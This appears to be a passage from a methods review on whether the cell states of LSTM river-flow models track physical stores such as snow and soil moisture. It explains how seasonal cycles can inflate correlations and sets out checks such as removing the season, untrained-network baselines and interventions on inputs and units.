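Some recent studies use mass-conserving LSTMs, in which water entering the network either stays in a cell or leaves as a tracked flow. In *Interpreting LSTM and MC-LSTM internal states with hydrological physics*, González Planet and Juez (2026) found cells that correlated above 0.5 with snow in all four of their Pyrenean basins. Their cells for evapotranspiration, the loss of water to the air, correlated poorly with it over time. In *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling* (2026), correlations with satellite soil moisture reached 0.8. In one version of that network, the fast store followed moisture near the surface and the slow store followed moisture around plant roots. In another version, both followed moisture around the roots more closely, so conserving water doesn't determine what each cell stands for.

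A network can also predict flow well without separate stores. *Effective catchment hydrologic representations are low-dimensional but interaction-dependent* (2026) reports a median skill score of 0.74 (1 is perfect) across 187 dry catchments for LSTMs with only one state. That single state has to summarise everything the river's past contributes, so it is unlikely to match any one physical store.

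Nagumo, Woods and Rico-Ramirez (2026), in *The Unreliable Narrator*, question whether cell states can be interpreted physically at all. They retrained the same network with different versions of its underlying software. In one catchment, the NSE stayed within 0.01 of 0.88, while the averages and spreads of the cell values changed noticeably. They argue that cell states should be stable before anyone interprets them physically.

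This is a good reason not to expect unit 48, one of the two units with the largest weights in the British snow probe, to track snow in another training run. It is weaker evidence against the probe results, which don't depend on the units' numbers or signs. Lees and colleagues report similar results from networks with different random starting weights. Comparing probe scores across the software versions would settle the question more directly than comparing averages.

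### Two seasonal series correlate anyway

Snow is deep in late winter and absent in summer, so a unit that only follows the time of year will correlate with snow even if it doesn't track how much has fallen. Two sine waves with a period of one year have a correlation of 0.87 when one lags the other by 30 days, and 0.71 when the lag is 45 days.

Real series also vary from year to year. If the season accounts for 90 per cent of a unit's variance and 80 per cent of the snow's, and the remaining variation is unrelated, the correlation is √(0.9 × 0.8) = 0.85 without a lag and 0.74 with a lag of 30 days. Either correlation is high enough that the unit could be reported as a snow cell.

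A probe on the whole state is even more exposed, because it can adjust the timing. For any lag φ,

```
cos(ωt − φ) = cos(φ) × cos(ωt) + sin(φ) × sin(ωt)
```

If one unit peaks in January and another in April, a weighted sum of the two can reproduce a smooth annual cycle that peaks on any date. The probe can therefore fit such a cycle without any information about snow or soil.

Ten years of daily data give 3,650 rows but only ten winters for testing whether a unit follows the amount of snow. Kratzert and colleagues report correlations averaged over 365-day sequences, each covering a single annual cycle, so these correlations can't show whether the snow cell reaches a higher value in a snowier year.

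### Checks that separate a store from a season

#### Removing the season

The analyst can calculate the average for each calendar date across years, subtract it from both the unit and the reference, and correlate what is left. In the following invented example, snow and both units are at zero every September, and their values on 1 March are:

| Year | Snow (mm of water) | Unit X | Unit Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
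| 1 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 200 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 300 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 200 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

Over all eight dates, unit X has a correlation of 0.98 with snow and unit Y 0.89, so both look like snow units. With the averages removed, unit X's correlation is 1 and unit Y's is 0, which shows that unit Y only distinguishes winter from summer.

The two control experiments by Lees and colleagues bear on this. They trained probes on states from a different catchment, then on states from the same catchment shifted by 180 days:

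| Soil layer | Correct states | Another catchment | Shifted by 180 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–7 cm | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 7–28 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 28–100 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 100–289 cm | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

Shifting a smooth annual cycle by half a year inverts it, and a retrained probe can undo that by reversing its weights. If the probes had relied only on such a cycle, the shift would have lowered their scores only slightly. The large drops in the upper soil layers are therefore good evidence that the states carry information about more than the season. The scores of 0.63 and 0.50 for the deeper layers suggest that the season matters more there, as expected for soil that wets and dries slowly.

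States from another catchment did surprisingly well. British catchments have similar soil moisture because they share much of the same weather, so a large part of the original score isn't specific to the catchment. It could come from any good summary of recent British weather.

#### Testing unusual years

Snow remains correlated with temperature even after the season is removed, since mild winters usually have less of it. The analyst can separate the two by looking at years in which they disagree. In a cold, dry winter, a unit that tracks snow should stay low while one that tracks cold should be high. In a winter with heavy snowfall followed by a sudden thaw, the snow unit should drop within days. Choosing these years from the weather records before looking at the unit prevents the analyst from picking only the favourable ones.

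#### Comparing with an untrained network

An LSTM with random weights still mixes recent inputs into its state, and a probe may be able to read soil moisture from that mixture. Training the same probe on several untrained networks shows how much of the score doesn't depend on training the LSTM. The untrained networks need the same initial settings as the trained one, because these affect how long a cell keeps its value. A forget-gate bias of 0 gives gates of about 0.5, so a cell loses half its value in a day, while a bias of 3 gives gates of about 0.95, so the same loss takes two weeks.

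Neither control experiment in the British study is of this type. Calcraft, Splinter and colleagues (2024) come closer in *Do LSTM memory states reflect the relationships in reduced-complexity sandy shoreline models*. Throughout training, they probed an LSTM that predicts how beaches grow and shrink, looking for a quantity from a physics-based shoreline model. At five of six sites, the share of variance the probe explained rose by 0.3 to 0.6 over training, so most of those networks acquired the information by learning to predict the shoreline. However, training may also have lengthened the networks' memory in general, which would help a probe for almost any slowly changing quantity.

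#### Comparing with the raw inputs

An untrained network retains too little information over time to be a demanding baseline for snow that lasts for months. A stronger baseline gives the probe weather data directly, as running totals of rain and average temperatures over the past 7, 30, 90 and 180 days. For snow, the analyst can add an estimate from a simple formula that accumulates precipitation on freezing days and melts some of it on warm ones. If the probe does as well with these inputs as with the network's states, its success on the states doesn't show that the network has a snow store.

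Comparing units with the inputs as well as the target matters most when the inputs already include something close to the target. *Decoding LSTM to Reveal Baseflow Contributions in Fractured and Sedimentary Mountain Basins* (2026) reports strong correlations between the states of a 256-unit LSTM and estimates of the groundwater flowing into rivers in New Mexico. But the LSTM's inputs included two measures of snow water, and melting snow feeds much of that groundwater. A unit that only smoothed one of those inputs could produce a similar correlation. The groundwater estimates came from a model fitted separately to each of five years. With 256 units to choose from, a few slow signals are likely to match the estimates over five years by chance.

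#### Intervening on the weather and on the unit

Changing one input at a time breaks correlations that are always present in real weather. *Learning Land-Surface Hydrology World Model from Satellite Observations* (2026) adds artificial rain to maps of soil moisture. The soil moisture predicted by a GRU-based model rose about as much as ground stations record after real storms when rain fell on the whole region, but hardly changed when the same rain fell on one grid square. The model had apparently learned that only widespread rain wets the soil, which works on real data because storms cover large areas.

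In *HydroTuring*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) built 37 such physical tests for river models. Eighteen compare runs that differ in one respect. For example, warmer air with the same rain should reduce the flow, and a storm should not affect the flow on the days before it. A released LSTM for flood forecasting failed 6 of the 11 tests that applied to it. Conventional models also failed many tests, and they passed a similar share overall to the learned models. In both groups, models that predicted well could still fail physical tests. In a separate demonstration, a simple model that lost 15 per cent of its water without reporting the loss still had an NSE of 0.93, compared with 0.97 for a version that lost none.

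These tests use only the network's inputs and outputs, but an analyst can also record the units during the same paired runs. If two runs have equal precipitation and one is just warm enough for rain instead of snow, a snow unit should rise only in the colder run.

The last check is to change the unit's value. Suppose that across many winters, a cell value rises by 0.002 for every millimetre of water in the snowpack. Adding 0.1 to it on 1 March, with the weather unchanged, should have the same effect as 50 mm of extra water in the snowpack. The predicted flow should stay the same while temperatures are below freezing, rise during the melt by up to 50 mm in total, and return to normal once the snow is gone. An immediate rise would suggest that the unit acts more like wet soil, and no change would suggest that the network doesn't use it. Because a network like the one by Kratzert and colleagues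 predicts only the last day of each 365-day sequence, the analyst has to make the change on 1 March in every sequence that includes that date. Making changes of the same size to other units would show whether the delayed response is specific to this one.
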